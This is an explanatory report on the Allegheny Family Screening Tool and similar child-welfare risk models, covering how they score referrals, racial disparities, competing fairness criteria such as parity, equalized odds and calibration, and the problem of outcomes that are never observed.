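# Racial Disparities and Fairness Criteria in Child Protection Risk-Screening Tools: Evidence from US Agencies

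## What decision do these tools inform?

Child protection agencies in the United States use risk-screening tools to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. These tools are statistical models that turn existing government records on a family into a score, which a staff member reads before deciding whether to send an investigator to the home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first of these models, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in August 2016. Agencies in California and Colorado have since adopted similar models. Child protection agencies investigate Black families far more often than white families, so much of the research on these tools examines whether they widen or narrow that gap and what standard of fairness they should meet.

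Agencies call each report a referral, and a single referral may name several children. They either screen a referral in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), Child Welfare Monitor's commentary on the federal government's annual figures, reports 4.365 million referrals nationally in fiscal year 2024, of which agencies screened in 47.1%. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), gives a lower total of about 4.09 million but the same number screened in, 2,058,720. Agencies identified 532,228 children as victims that year, 65.4% of them as victims of neglect and 15.7% as victims of physical abuse.

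### One referral, from the phone call to the court

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh notices that a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The teacher is a mandated reporter, required by state law to report suspected abuse, and phones ChildLine, the state hotline. Neighbours and relatives can also report, either to ChildLine or to the county's own hotline. The referral then goes into one of two legal categories, and what happens next depends heavily on which one.

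Mandatory referrals, which Pennsylvania calls Child Protective Services (CPS), allege abuse as the statute defines it, including physical abuse, sexual abuse and severe neglect. County screeners can't decide whether to investigate these. An investigation must begin within 24 hours, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Discretionary referrals, called General Protective Services (GPS), mostly allege neglect but also cover truancy and parents' drug use. County staff may screen these out. The teacher's referral would be discretionary, as most are. After the AFST came in, 82% of referrals were discretionary and 18% were mandatory, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

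A call screener now spends 30 to 60 minutes on the referral, identifying everyone in the household and looking up what the county knows about them. The screener then makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides whether to close the referral, open a formal investigation, or order a field screen, in which a worker checks on the child in person before a final decision. Until 2016, the county required a field screen before staff could screen out a discretionary referral involving a child aged six or younger. When it introduced the AFST, the county lowered that age to three and added other triggers, such as a fourth referral in two years for a family it had not yet investigated. Comparisons of screening before and after the tool therefore need to account for the change in field-screen rules.

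If the supervisor screens the referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*, state law allows 60 days to complete this assessment and decide whether to accept the family for services. If the family is accepted, a case is opened, and a caseworker may then monitor the household or arrange services, some voluntary and some compulsory. Placing a child in foster care, known as home removal, requires a court order and can happen during the investigation or long after it. An investigation can also lead to an abuser's name being added to a state registry, but only if the referral was mandatory rather than discretionary.

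Discretionary does not mean trivial. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, followed 79,725 discretionary referrals that Allegheny County received between 2010 and September 2019. Staff screened in 44% of them. Within three months, 5.4% of all the discretionary referrals had led to the removal of at least one child, almost exactly the rate for mandatory referrals (5.3%), and among the discretionary referrals that staff screened in the rate was 9.2%. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county, which is worth knowing when reading their findings on it.)

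### Where the tool enters

The AFST informs one step in this sequence, the decision to screen a discretionary referral in or out. It also scores mandatory referrals, but the score cannot change what happens to them, because the county has investigated every one, both before and since August 2016. Evaluators can therefore use mandatory referrals to see how the rest of the system was changing over the same years.

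Investigators, caseworkers and judges do not see the AFST score. If the AFST changes who ends up in foster care, it does so indirectly, by changing which families the agency investigates.

Screeners had access to much of the same information before 2016. Allegheny County has an unusually complete data warehouse that links records across its agencies. It expected staff to consult these records but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and it could not check whether they had looked. One screener might treat a father's recent arrest as decisive while another ignored it. Screeners also hardly ever learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that when the developers ran their model on old referrals, they found that staff had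 screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases and screened out one in four of the highest-risk children. This comparison uses the model's own ranking as the measure of risk, so it cannot by itself prove that the screeners were wrong. The outcomes lend it some support. Among the referrals that staff screened in, only 1% of the lowest-risk ones led to foster care within two years, while about half of the highest-risk children were placed in that time.

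### How the AFST produces a score

The screener enters the people on the referral and clicks a button, and the software pulls their records from the data warehouse. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records as the sources for the second version of the model. The first version used public benefit records but not birth records. The data cover parents, alleged perpetrators and other children as well as the alleged victim. The tool gives no score if the county holds nothing beyond age, sex and address for anyone on the referral. This was the case for about a tenth of referrals in early 2017.

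For each child the model estimates a probability:

p = Pr(home removal within two years, if the referral is screened in, given the household's records)

Home removal within two years is therefore the prediction target, the recorded event that the developers trained the model to predict. They built Version 2 by fitting a LASSO regression, which drops variables that add little to the prediction, to 45,801 records of children whose referrals were screened in by the county between April 2010 and July 2014. The regression kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. In records held back for testing, a randomly chosen child who was later removed had about a 76% chance of being ranked above a randomly chosen child who was not, compared with 50% if the ranking were random.

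The screener sees a risk score from 1 to 20 instead of p, the child's predicted chance of removal. The developers ranked the children in the historical data by p and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups, so each score covers 5% of those children. Because the scores are based on rank, a 10 does not mean half the risk of a 20. A 20 means that the child's predicted chance of removal falls in the top 5%, and about 55% of the test referrals with that score ended in a placement within two years.

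Every child in the household gets a score, but the tool displays only the highest. If a seven-year-old scores 12 and an older sibling scores 16, the screener sees 16. The scale is set so that 15% of children score 18 or above, yet 24% of referrals met Version 2's high-risk rule, because one high-scoring child is enough to make the whole household count as high-risk.

Version 1 of the tool ignored the current allegation and based its score on the family's recorded past. Screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation, and Vaithianathan and colleagues suspected that leaving it out had made the tool less credible to screeners. Version 2 added the category of the allegation, such as neglect or sexual abuse, as a predictor.

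The developers also dropped one of the original model's two scores. Version 1 had scored the chance of home removal and the chance that somebody would report the child again after a screen-out, and had shown whichever score was higher. But a high re-referral score could simply reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline. Initial reporting is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future reports tended to over-represent Black children. Version 2, in use from late 2018, and Version 3, which followed in July 2019, predict only removal.

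Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it left race out of the tool because including it did not make the scores more accurate. It concedes that other inputs, including criminal justice history, correlate with race. The scores differ accordingly. Through the end of 2017, 47% of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of white children, while 10% of Black children and 18% of white children scored between 1 and 9.

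A more basic worry is that the model predicts removal, while the county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Removal depends on an investigator, a supervisor and a judge as well as on what happens in the home, so the model may partly be predicting how the system responds to certain families. The county argues that removal is reasonably independent of the child welfare office because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. The developers acknowledge the concern and checked the scores against records from the local children's hospital. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury. This is decent evidence that the score reflects more than officials' decisions, though the link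 was weaker for Black children (an odds ratio of 1.41) than for other children (1.89).

### The protocols

For most referrals, the screener sees the score and has full discretion. The county has attached rules to the highest and lowest scores, and these rules have changed over time.

| Period | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | "Mandatory screen-in" flag at 18 or above; supervisors may override it | No rule |
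| November 2018 to October 2019 | High-risk protocol: highest score 18 to 20 and a child aged 16 or younger | Low-risk protocol: highest score 10 or below and every child 12 or older |
| From October 2019 | High-risk protocol continues | Low-risk protocol widened: highest score 12 or below and every child 7 or older |

When a referral meets the high-risk protocol, the software shows a notice instead of a numeric score and sets the default decision to screen in. A supervisor who wants to screen the referral out must override that default and justify the override in writing. The low-risk protocol sets a default or recommendation to screen out, and supervisors have not needed special approval to depart from it. In its first form, it applied to only about 4% of referrals. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that supervisors regularly override both defaults. They did so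 under Version 1, when the "mandatory" flag led to an investigation only 61% of the time and staff screened in 31% of low-scoring referrals.

### Racial disparity in the system around the tool

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's population is Black, while roughly half of its referrals involve a Black child. The first figure is a share of people of all ages. The second is a share of referrals, which name more than two children on average, and Rittenhouse and colleagues class a referral as Black if any of those children is Black. Adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap. Screening widens it slightly. From 2010 to 2019, referrals involving a Black child made up 50% of discretionary referrals and 55% of those that staff screened in.

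The national pattern is similar. Research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Black children in the United States are 88% more likely than white children to undergo a maltreatment investigation, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by age 18. In 2019, agencies found 13.8 per 1,000 Black children to be victims of maltreatment, compared with 7.8 per 1,000 white children.

Researchers disagree about how much of this disparity reflects greater need and how much reflects biased decisions. Poverty raises the risk of maltreatment, and several studies find that racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrink or reverse after accounting for income. Other studies find that doctors report suspected abuse more readily when the child is Black and overlook it more often when the child is white. Either way, much of the disparity exists before a screener takes the call, and a screening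 tool does not affect who gets reported.

### What the county and the state say screening is for

The AFST grew out of a request for proposals that Allegheny County issued in 2014. The county's *Decision Support Tools and Predictive Analytics in Human Services RFP* records a $500,000 contract dated 1 September of that year. The request had three aims: to make service decisions based on county records more efficient and consistent, to ensure that public resources went equitably to the county's most vulnerable clients, and to improve residents' health, safety and well-being. These aims were broad because the request covered human services in general. The project did not settle on the child protection hotline until mid-2015.

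The county has since stated narrower objectives for the tool. It wants screeners to miss fewer children who face future maltreatment, to open fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to use data more consistently. If an agency only becomes stricter or more lenient about what it investigates, it will make progress on one of the first two objectives and lose ground on the other. Ranking referrals more accurately can improve both, which is the main argument for using a model.

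State law sets the purpose of the wider system. Pennsylvania's *Child Protective Services Law* requires each county to have procedures for assessing the risk of harm to a child and to "prioritize the response and services to children most at risk". It also directs counties to preserve family life wherever appropriate. For discretionary referrals, *Principles and goals of general protective services* (Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, 2014) defines the primary purpose as protecting children's rights and welfare, which includes helping parents. None of these statements of purpose mentions race. In the 2014 request, equity means directing resources to the most vulnerable.

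A fairness criterion is a condition that scores or decisions must meet across racial groups. It can follow from an agency's goals. For example, if screening exists to reach the children most at risk, then children at equal risk should have an equal chance of being investigated, whatever their race. People may also choose a criterion independently of those goals, because they want one that applies to any agency or because they object to heavy investigation of Black families even where the agency's goals would seem to justify it.

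## What does it mean for a screening tool to be fair?

Researchers usually judge the fairness of risk scores by one of three criteria for comparing racial groups: equal screen-in rates, equal error rates or calibration. A tool that meets one will generally fail the others.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Some referrals need an investigation and some do not, and the agency screens each one in or out. That leaves four possible results.

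| | Investigation needed | Investigation not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Screened in** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Screened out** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Someone has to decide what counts as a referral that needed investigation. Evaluators of the AFST often use home removal, which is a rough test. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) points out that an investigation can be justified even if the child stays at home. Agencies also rarely learn whether the referrals they screen out needed investigation. The definitions below set both problems aside by assuming that this is known for every referral. They also assume that staff investigate exactly the referrals the tool flags.

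Five rates follow from the four counts, where N is the number of referrals in a group:

- Base rate: p = (TP + FN) / N, the share of referrals that needed an investigation.
- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of referrals needing an investigation that got one.
- False negative rate: FNR = 1 − TPR, the share of those same referrals that the agency missed.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of referrals not needing an investigation that got one anyway.
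- Positive predictive value, or precision: PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the share of investigated referrals that needed it.

The false positive rate (FPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives, which are families the agency investigated but should have left alone. FPR is the number of false positives divided by the number of all families who should have been left alone. PPV is the share of investigated families that were not false positives.

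In the formulas below, D = 1 means the agency screens the referral in, and D = 0 means it screens the referral out. Y = 1 means the referral needed an investigation, and Y = 0 means it did not. G is the family's group, S is the risk score, and the vertical bar means "among".

### Equal screen-in rates

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

Under the criterion that computer scientists call demographic parity or statistical parity, the agency investigates the same share of each group's referrals. This protects any one group from a higher investigation rate, whatever the reason for the difference. The criterion is also easy to check, because nobody has to establish which investigations were needed.

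Requiring a tool to flag the same percentage of each group ignores differences in need. Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals from group A, of which 100 need an investigation, and 1,000 from group B, of which 200 do. A tool that never made a mistake would flag 10% of group A and 20% of group B, so it would fail the test. To pass with the same 300 investigations, the county would have to investigate 150 referrals from each group. Even with perfect knowledge, it would then investigate 50 referrals in group A that didn't need it and miss 50 in group B that did. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects to the criterion on these grounds. It adds that a decision-maker could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

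*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), which uses child welfare data, likewise warns that the criterion may be a poor fit where base rates differ because groups have different needs. A raw gap in screen-in rates is therefore different from an unwarranted disparity, which is a gap between groups of children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

The criterion also does not equalize investigation rates when one group is reported more often. Black children are so over-represented in Allegheny County's referrals that staff who screened in the same share of Black and white referrals would still investigate Black families far more often per capita.

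### Equal error rates

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

Under the criterion that Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, a tool must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for every racial group. Families who do not need an investigation are then equally likely to get one whatever their race, and children who do need one are equally likely to be missed. A tool that predicts perfectly meets this criterion. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criterion gives developers a reason to collect better data on groups for whom their predictions are poor.

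*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against requiring equal false positive rates across groups. Suppose an agency investigates every family whose true risk is above a threshold that is the same for everyone. If more of group B's families are at high risk, more of them will be above the threshold, and some of those will turn out not to have needed a visit. Group B will therefore usually have the higher false positive rate, even though the agency has held every family to one standard.

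Closing the gap generally means using a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where black defendants had the higher rate of rearrest for violent crime. They suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would replace that threshold with one of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Some white defendants would then be jailed at risk levels that do not justify it. Releasing more high-risk defendants would also harm black neighbourhoods, where many of the victims would live. In child protection, the equivalent would be needless investigations in the group with the lower base rate and more children at risk being missed in the group with the higher one.

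A tool can also pass a fairness test by becoming less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the false positive rates in the same data by discarding information about black defendants, but the rates became equal only when the scores were almost useless. The scores then ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 57% of the time, compared with 76% before.

### Calibration

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

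Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group. If half the white children who score 20 later enter foster care, so should half the Black children who score 20. Without calibration, a screener who knew the figures would have reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the family's race. Chouldechova and colleagues note that calibration is often the main or only fairness test for tools that advise staff rather than make the decision.

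A calibrated score can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone. If black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can use these scores to turn away reliable black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. A screening tool that relied too heavily on a family's address could similarly give careful parents in poor neighbourhoods high risk scores.

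Predictive parity is closely related to calibration, but it requires equal PPV across groups. It compares all flagged referrals together instead of score by score, which can lead to a different conclusion about fairness. For example, a tool might flag scores of 18 and 20, where an 18 means a 30% chance of removal in both groups and a 20 means 50%. If 80 of group A's 100 flagged children score 18 and the rest score 20, its PPV is 34%. If group B has the opposite mix, its PPV is 46%, so the tool fails predictive parity even though its scores are perfectly calibrated.

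Predictive parity also covers only the referrals the tool flags. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), about a model that predicts whether returning a foster child to the family will succeed, rejects the criterion for this reason. An agency could have equal PPV across groups and still screen out more endangered children from one group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Researchers who studied school and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s found that plausible definitions of fairness could contradict each other. The debate resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally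 accurate for both races.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how. Take a group of N referrals, of which pN need an investigation. The tool catches TPR × pN of them. PPV then fixes how many false positives come with each correct flag, namely (1 − PPV) / PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N referrals that did not need an investigation gives the false positive rate:

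FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p / (1 − p), the odds that a referral needs an investigation, can differ on the right-hand side. The group with the higher base rate must therefore have the higher false positive rate.

Return to groups A and B, and give the tool a PPV of 40% and a TPR of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
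| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed an investigation | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 50%) | 50 | 100 |
| All flagged (PPV 40%) | 125 | 250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 150 |
| Did not need an investigation | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 18.75% |

The tool is equally precise in both groups and detects the same share of the children who need help. Yet a family that doesn't need an investigation is more than twice as likely to get one if it is in group B. The developers could not have prevented this difference in false positive rates while keeping precision and detection equal.

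The county could equalise the false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept PPV at 40% in both groups and lowered group B's false positive rate to 8.3%, the tool could flag only about 44 of the 200 referrals in group B that needed an investigation, instead of 100. If it kept detection at 50% and raised group A's false positive rate to 18.75%, it would investigate about 94 more families in group A without finding any more children in need. A more accurate model for group B would be a better solution, but the county may not have the data to build one. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be the best compromise in at least some cases, and that separate cutoffs for each group are one way to do it.

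In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a tool had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, those base rates alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. In place of equal error rates, they require that referrals needing an investigation have the same average score in both groups, and that referrals not needing one do too. Call these averages y and x. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, they must add up to the number of referrals in each group that needed an investigation. For groups A and B, this gives two equations:

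900x + 100y = 100

800x + 200y = 200

If the two groups have different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which describes a tool that is never wrong. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so an imperfect tool can satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to human screeners.

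Equal screen-in rates conflict with the other criteria too. A group's screen-in rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their screen-in rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which makes the tool no better than choosing referrals at random. A calibrated score also cannot have the same distribution in both groups when base rates differ, because its average in each group must equal that group's base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy any two of the three criteria. It also shows that as long as the data on two groups differ, a tool can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another.

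### What the mathematics leaves open

These results rule out certain combinations of criteria but do not show which criteria are better. Kleinberg and his co-authors say they are not recommending one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

How much each kind of error matters depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to jail someone. A child protection investigation resembles both, because it is a second look at a child who may be in danger, but it also subjects the family to official questioning that could end with the child in foster care. Parents and children in the same household may have opposite interests in which error the agency avoids.

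Corbett-Davies and Goel are less troubled by the impossibility results, because they think the conflicting criteria are mostly poor measures of fairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people at equal risk alike. This is also a choice, since it accepts unequal false positive rates, and they acknowledge that it depends on measuring the right outcome. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, developed a way to interview the people affected about what they consider fair while they examine a model's predictions. An agency that wants to defend its choice of fairness criterion will eventually have to state the purpose of its screening.

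### Recorded base rates

All of this arithmetic depends on p, which comes from records. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) objects that these records show reported abuse rather than abuse itself. Much maltreatment never reaches an agency, and some families are watched more closely than others. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children treated for fractures, in which doctors were four times as likely to report Black and Latino children to child protection as white children, regardless of how likely abuse was to have caused the injury.

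Unequal reporting can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose neighbours and teachers make 500 additional, groundless reports about families in group B, and the agency screens them all out. Group B's base rate falls from 20% to 13.3%, its screen-in rate from 25% to 16.7%, and its false positive rate from 18.75% to 11.5%. The tool now looks much fairer to group B, even though the agency has investigated the same families as before and 500 more families have been reported.

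Closer scrutiny can also raise the recorded base rate. If officials remove Black children more readily than other children in the same circumstances, the scores will overstate the danger to Black children. A calibration check won't reveal this, because it compares the scores with those same removals. The records alone also can't show how much of a gap in base rates reflects a real difference in maltreatment. If two groups had equal rates of maltreatment but unequal rates of removal, the fairness criteria would be compatible when measured against maltreatment but would conflict when measured against removals.

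## How can errors be counted when most outcomes are never seen?

To count false positives and false negatives, an evaluator has to know which referrals needed an investigation, but agency records rarely show this. If staff screen out the referral for the seven-year-old whose teacher phoned ChildLine, nobody finds out what an investigator would have seen in the home, and if they screen it in, nobody finds out how the child would have fared without the visit.

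Statisticians describe this problem with two potential outcomes for each referral. Y¹ is what happens to the child if the agency screens the referral in, and Y⁰ is what happens if it screens the referral out. The records can show only one of them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is on record only for cases that received a particular decision.

The AFST predicts removal after a screen-in, so its developers lacked Y¹ for the children who were screened out. Chouldechova and colleagues had 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child on each referral, and staff had screened in 46,503 of them. The developers could train and test the model only on those, although screeners also need reliable scores for the other 40%. About 53% of screened-out children were the subject of a new allegation within two years, and early checks suggested that the model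 also worked on those who were soon referred again and then investigated. But children who were reported again may differ from those who were not.

Bail researchers can partly get around this problem because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. They can use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants. The developers of Allegheny's tool could not apply this method directly because the county's screeners and supervisors work in the same room and influence one another's decisions.

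A missing Y⁰ can also make a correct flag look like a false positive. If an investigator visits, arranges help and the child is never harmed, the records show an investigation and no harm. Suppose two groups, A and B, have the same need, and a tool flags exactly the children who would come to harm if left alone. Suppose also that investigations always prevent the harm, but staff investigate more of the flagged children in group A.

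| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would suffer harm without an investigation (all flagged) | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and investigated, so harm prevented | 150 | 50 |
| Harm on record | 50 | 150 |
| No harm on record | 950 | 850 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 15.8% | 5.9% |

The actual false positive rate is zero in both groups. An auditor working from the records would conclude that the tool was biased against group A, but group A had only received more help. The example adapts one about school tutoring in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, by Amanda Coston and her co-authors.

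### Stand-ins for maltreatment

Maltreatment is also mostly hidden, so evaluators use a recorded event in its place. The choice of event matters because each one depends on people's decisions, and some of those people work for the agency being evaluated.

| Stand-in | Who produces it | Available after a screen-out? | How the tool could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home removal | Investigator, supervisor, judge | Only if a later referral leads to an investigation | Indirectly, by changing which families staff investigate |
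| Substantiation | Investigator | Only if a later referral leads to an investigation | Indirectly, or directly if investigators see the score |
| Re-referral | Whoever calls the hotline | Yes | Indirectly, if an investigation changes what happens at home or who is watching |
| Re-investigation | The caller and the screener | Yes | Directly, because the tool informs the next screening decision |
| Hospital injury | Families who seek care, and hospital staff | Yes | By changing what happens to the child |

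Chouldechova and colleagues chose home removal partly because screeners do not decide it. They worried about a feedback loop in which staff would confirm the model's predictions, for instance by substantiating allegations (finding that the evidence supports them) in cases it had marked as risky. In *Better Together*, their report on the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills (2026) also treat removal as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files.

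Removal is still an official decision, and courts may check it less than Allegheny County suggests. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with an investigator who recommends removal. Pennsylvania's courts may be stricter, but if they are not, an investigator's bias would directly affect the recorded outcome.

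Counting removals also misses the children it would be most useful to find, those who suffer at home unreported. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a child on it enters foster care within six months. For that to happen, someone normally has to report the family again and staff have to screen the new referral in. Otherwise, the screen-out counts as correct. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes officials remove only children who really are maltreated. They argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often officials get this wrong, so comparisons over time remain informative. That is reasonable for investigators' judgement, since investigators don't see the score. But the AFST does affect whether a second referral is investigated, and so whether a missed child is counted.

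Fewer investigations look like errors when they are judged by substantiation rather than removal, because substantiation is a lower bar. Before the AFST, 43% of Allegheny's discretionary referrals involving a Black child ended in an investigation with no removal within six months, while only 25% ended in an investigation with no substantiated allegation. For referrals involving white children, the figures were 37% and 22%. Rittenhouse and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they are shares of all referrals, so they can't be compared with the rate defined earlier.

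Agencies can observe re-referrals whether or not they investigated the original referral. But re-referrals depend on callers, who may be biased or mistaken, and they also change with the law. At the end of 2014 Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose, so a re-referral model trained on earlier data would have been out of date. Counting only re-referrals that led to an investigation filters out some groundless calls, but it makes the measure depend again on the screener's judgement, which the tool influences.

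Hospital records are the source most independent of the agency. For their trial, Grimon and Mills linked them to child welfare files and built an index of harm from conditions associated with abuse and neglect. More than half of the children with maltreatment confirmed in hospital fell in the top 1% of that index, which suggests that it picks up serious cases. It will do less well with ordinary neglect, because a hungry, unwashed child may never be hospitalized. Some children are also hospitalized because of accidents.

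Predicting foster care more accurately would not make it a better proxy for severe maltreatment. Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", in which one imagines a tool that predicts foster care perfectly and considers which objections remain. One is that removal may correspond more closely to severe maltreatment in one racial group than in another.

### Errors in testing the first AFST

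Even recorded outcomes can give a misleading count of errors if a developer tests the model carelessly. Developers usually guard against this by training a model on some cases and testing it on separate ones. Chouldechova and colleagues disclosed that the first AFST had not had a clean test.

The developers had set aside a random 30% of the records for testing. Each record covered one child on one referral, so a girl could be in the training data while her brother, named in the same phone call, was in the test data. Siblings share much of their family history and often enter foster care together, so the training data in effect contained part of the answer. The same child could also appear in both sets through different referrals. Chouldechova and colleagues think the split siblings caused most of the resulting overestimate of the model's accuracy.

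The developers had also chosen the model's 71 variables by checking which ones predicted removal in the full data, before they set aside records for testing. Some variables may therefore have been chosen because they happened to fit the test cases. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was, but they did not change the scores that screeners saw. The developers say that finding the errors sooner would not have changed the decision to deploy.

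For the corrected test, they kept all records for any given child or referral in either the training set (32,086 records) or the test set (14,417 records). They then built a copy of the first AFST, using only the training records to choose its variables. The copy had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74, meaning it had a 74% chance of ranking a child who was later removed above one who was not. With a cutoff at the top quarter of scores (16 and above), the true positive rate was 54% and the false positive rate was 20%.

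About 13% of screened-in children entered foster care within two years. At that rate, out of 1,000 such children, the copy would flag about 70 of the 130 who were later removed, miss the other 60, and flag about 174 who were not removed. These are historical figures for Version 1, whose mandatory flag began at 18, not 16. They also cover only the children whom staff chose to investigate, so the rates among all referrals could be better or worse.

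### Estimating what would have happened without an investigation

Coston and colleagues tried to estimate the missing Y⁰. They used data on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 variables for each call. Their outcome was re-referral within six months. They could not use removal because the agency does not remove children from homes it has not investigated.

They compared two models. One followed standard practice and predicted re-referral from all the calls together, whatever staff had decided. The other, which they call counterfactual, learned only from screened-out calls and so predicted re-referral in the absence of an investigation. To apply it to the screened-in calls they needed three assumptions:

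- An investigation of one family does not affect what happens to another.
- Every call had some chance of a screen-out.
- The data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the chance of re-referral.

They then tested both models against an estimate of Y⁰ for each call:

φ = m(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − e(X))] × (Y − m(X))

Here X is the information on the call, m(X) is the predicted chance of re-referral if staff screen it out, and e(X) is the predicted chance that staff screen it in. As before, D = 1 means a screen-in and Y = 1 means the outcome occurred. For a screened-in call, the second term is zero, so the estimate is the prediction. For a screened-out call, the formula corrects the prediction by its observed error, with more weight when a screen-out was unlikely. If staff screen in 80% of calls like this one, the weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5, because the call represents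 itself and four similar calls that staff screened in. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either m or e is correct.

Sums of these estimates give the error rates. For example, the true positive rate is the sum of φ over flagged calls divided by the sum of φ over all calls.

Changing the evaluation method reversed the conclusion about fairness. The counterfactual model was poorly calibrated by race when evaluated against recorded outcomes. It seemed to overestimate the risk to Black children because staff had investigated Black families more often and those investigations had reduced later re-referrals. When evaluated against the estimates of Y⁰, the model was well calibrated for both races, while the standard model underestimated risk for both Black and white children.

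Data on foster care placements support the same conclusion. If each model had screened in half of the calls, the standard model would have screened in just over half of the cases in which a child was placed in foster care, compared with 73% for the counterfactual model. The standard model predicted placement slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, while the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62. These checks assume that social workers generally place the right children, but it would be odd for a sound measure of risk to rank those children so low.

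The third assumption is the weakest, and no one can test it. Coston and colleagues included the screeners' ratings of risk and danger, which helps. But if screeners also respond to something that is not recorded, such as a caller's obvious fear, then the screened-out calls were safer than their records suggest, and the model will underestimate the danger in the calls that were screened in.

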